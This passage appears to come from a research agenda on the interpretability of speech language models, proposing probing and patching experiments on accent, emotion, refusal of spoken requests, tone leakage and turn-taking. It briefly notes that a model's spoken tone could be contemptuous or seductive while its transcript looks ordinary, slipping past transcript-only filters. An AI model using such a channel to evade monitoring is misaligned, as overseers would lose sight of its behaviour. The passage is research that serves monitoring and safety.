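which can reveal a preference too weak to change the decision. Suppose the hypothesis is that a representation of accent shifts s. Glazer and colleagues could tell four English accents apart with 97% accuracy from Whisper's encoder, so at least some speech models retain this information.

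The researcher would use other speakers and unrelated sentences to find the directions that best separate accents, then remove those directions while Qwen2-Audio answers. If a new probe could no longer detect the accent but the gap in s stayed the same, that would count against the hypothesis. Removing random directions instead would show how much of any change comes from general damage.

Emotion is easier to start with than age because one person can say the same sentence happily and angrily, while comparing ages requires many speakers or voice conversion. The questions put to the model also have to be ones whose answers shouldn't depend on the voice. A model may be right to react to fear in "Is the back door locked?", but fear shouldn't change its answer about the capital of France.

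This work could also test He and colleagues' proposal to make models rely mainly on a codec's "semantic" tokens when following instructions. Because Mimi's semantic tokens closely follow the sound of speech, such tokens may still carry much of the information about the speaker. A probe for accent would show whether they do.

### Refusing spoken requests

In five models that take in audio, Foo and Lee found that refusal depended mainly on the text model inside each one, and much less on the connecting parts they tested between the audio and the text model. A pattern learned from written requests largely carried over to spoken ones. Some of this may reflect wording, because the harmful and harmless requests were phrased differently. They also measured how the model was likely to begin its reply, which didn't always predict the rest.

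Behaviour can still differ between speech and text. He and colleagues tested models in a workplace setting where the instructions prohibited emotion recognition. GPT-4o refused to name the emotion in 43.1% of 174 recordings, but always refused when it received only the transcript. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the sentences were emotionally neutral and the transcripts gave little indication of the speaker's emotion.

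Qwen2.5-Omni suits the next experiment because it reliably refuses harmful requests and can speak. Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing. The hypothesis is that Qwen2.5-Omni uses the same representation to refuse a person's spoken request as a written one. Volunteers would record harmful requests from an existing safety test and harmless ones with similar phrasing. The set would need borderline cases, because if the model refuses every harmful request, there is no variation among them for a probe to predict.

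The researcher would train a probe on the written requests to predict refusal, then apply it to the recordings. If the probe predicted refusals of new written requests but not spoken ones, that would count against a shared representation. If it worked on both, the researcher could then run a causal test. This would mean taking a request that the model refuses in writing but answers in speech, copying the activations from the written version into the spoken one, and seeing whether the model now refuses.

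*AOR-Bench* (2026) could help researchers look for effects that don't go through a transcript. It tests whether models wrongly refuse speech that sounds harmful by itself but is harmless given the background sound. For example, a threat might be innocent if the recording also contained a director giving notes at a rehearsal. Playing the same words with and without the background would show whether the refusal representation responds to anything besides the words. The director shouldn't say anything that explains the scene, because the transcript would include it.

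### What gets past the text

The hypothesis is that the tone of a spoken question affects how the model's reply sounds, even when the reply's words stay the same. Qwen3-Omni is the best model for testing this because a researcher can change the question's audio features while keeping the reply's words fixed.

The researcher would supply the features from a whispered, ordinary, angry or sad version of the question and keep the words of the reply fixed as "Yes, it's locked". The researcher would then test whether a classifier or human listeners could identify the question's tone from the spoken reply. If neither did better than chance, that would count against the hypothesis.

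The classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum for how much information got past the text. With K equally common tones and an error rate e,

information ≥ log₂ K − H(e) − e × log₂(K − 1)

where H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given guess is wrong. With four tones and 70% accuracy, this gives 2 − 0.88 − 0.48, or about 0.64 bits per reply. At 25% accuracy it gives zero.

To make this estimate valid, the researcher has to test the classifier on questions from speakers who are not in its training data. Otherwise it might identify the speaker from some trace in the reply and guess the tone from that person's training recordings. The Talker's output voice should also stay the same throughout.

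This question ranks below refusal because a change in tone is often harmless and sometimes welcome. It would matter more if a model could sound contemptuous or seductive while its transcript looked ordinary, since a filter that checks only the transcript would miss the tone.

### Words or silence

A model might start speaking because the user's question sounds complete or because the user has gone quiet. Shih and colleagues provide a useful measure of completeness:

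ζ(p) = 1 − D(X_N ‖ X_p) / D(X_N ‖ X_0)

Here X_p is a language model's estimate of the reasoning and answer after the first p of N words, and D measures how far one estimate is from another. Completeness, ζ, is 0 before the question starts and 1 at the end. If D is 10 with no words and 0.5 after "What is the capital of France", then ζ is already 0.95, even if the user goes on to say "is it New York or Paris?"

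Shih and colleagues used this measure to teach Moshi when to start reasoning. It could also help explain when a model starts talking. PersonaPlex is better than Moshi for testing this, because Moshi talks over nearly every pause. The hypothesis is that completeness makes PersonaPlex more likely to speak.

The researcher would insert the same 600 milliseconds of silence at points where ζ is low and where it is high, then record the score of the end-of-padding token in every frame. If the score rose equally at both, the hypothesis would be wrong and silence would be the more likely cause. The pitch of "France" may also signal the end of the question, so the researcher could use resynthesis to give the word before each pause the same pitch pattern.

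The steering experiments by Chang and colleagues don't show what normally makes a model stop talking, so that needs a separate experiment. While PersonaPlex is talking, the researcher could play "wait", a cough and a burst of noise, all equally loud. If it stopped equally often for all three, it would probably be reacting to sound rather than to words.

### Three infrastructure projects

A group that wants to help other researchers could write a TransformerLens adapter for Moshi, release a set of SAEs, or record a corpus of matched speech.

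| Project | Who would benefit most | Questions it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi adapter | People studying Moshi, PersonaPlex and close relatives; text researchers new to speech | 1 and 5 | Needs upkeep, and doesn't cover Qwen-Omni |
| SAEs for a speech generator | People exploring without a clear hypothesis; groups with little compute | Mainly 4 and 5 | Tied to one model, and someone has to interpret the features |
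| Corpus of matched recordings | People studying any open model; testers of closed ones; speech scientists | 2, 3 and 4; some of 5 | Takes time to record and check; developers may train on it |

The corpus would probably help the most people. It would work on future models, and it is the only one of the three that people could use to test closed systems. If 40 people each read 60 sentences in four styles, that gives 9,600 recordings, or a little over five hours of audio at two seconds each. Each person would contribute eight minutes of finished audio, though the recording sessions would take much longer. The corpus would be large enough for experiments on tone, but it would have too few speakers to measure small differences between accents.

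The speakers would have to agree to the release of recordings that could identify them. He and colleagues note that Illinois law requires written consent before a company collects voiceprints. The group should also keep some speakers and sentences private, because a model trained on the public recordings could do well on them from memory.

An adapter would be cheaper, and a group already working on Moshi might write much of the code anyway. The cost of training SAEs is a smaller obstacle than the work of interpreting their features. The corpus's matched recordings would make that work much easier, so it would make sense to build the corpus before training the SAEs.
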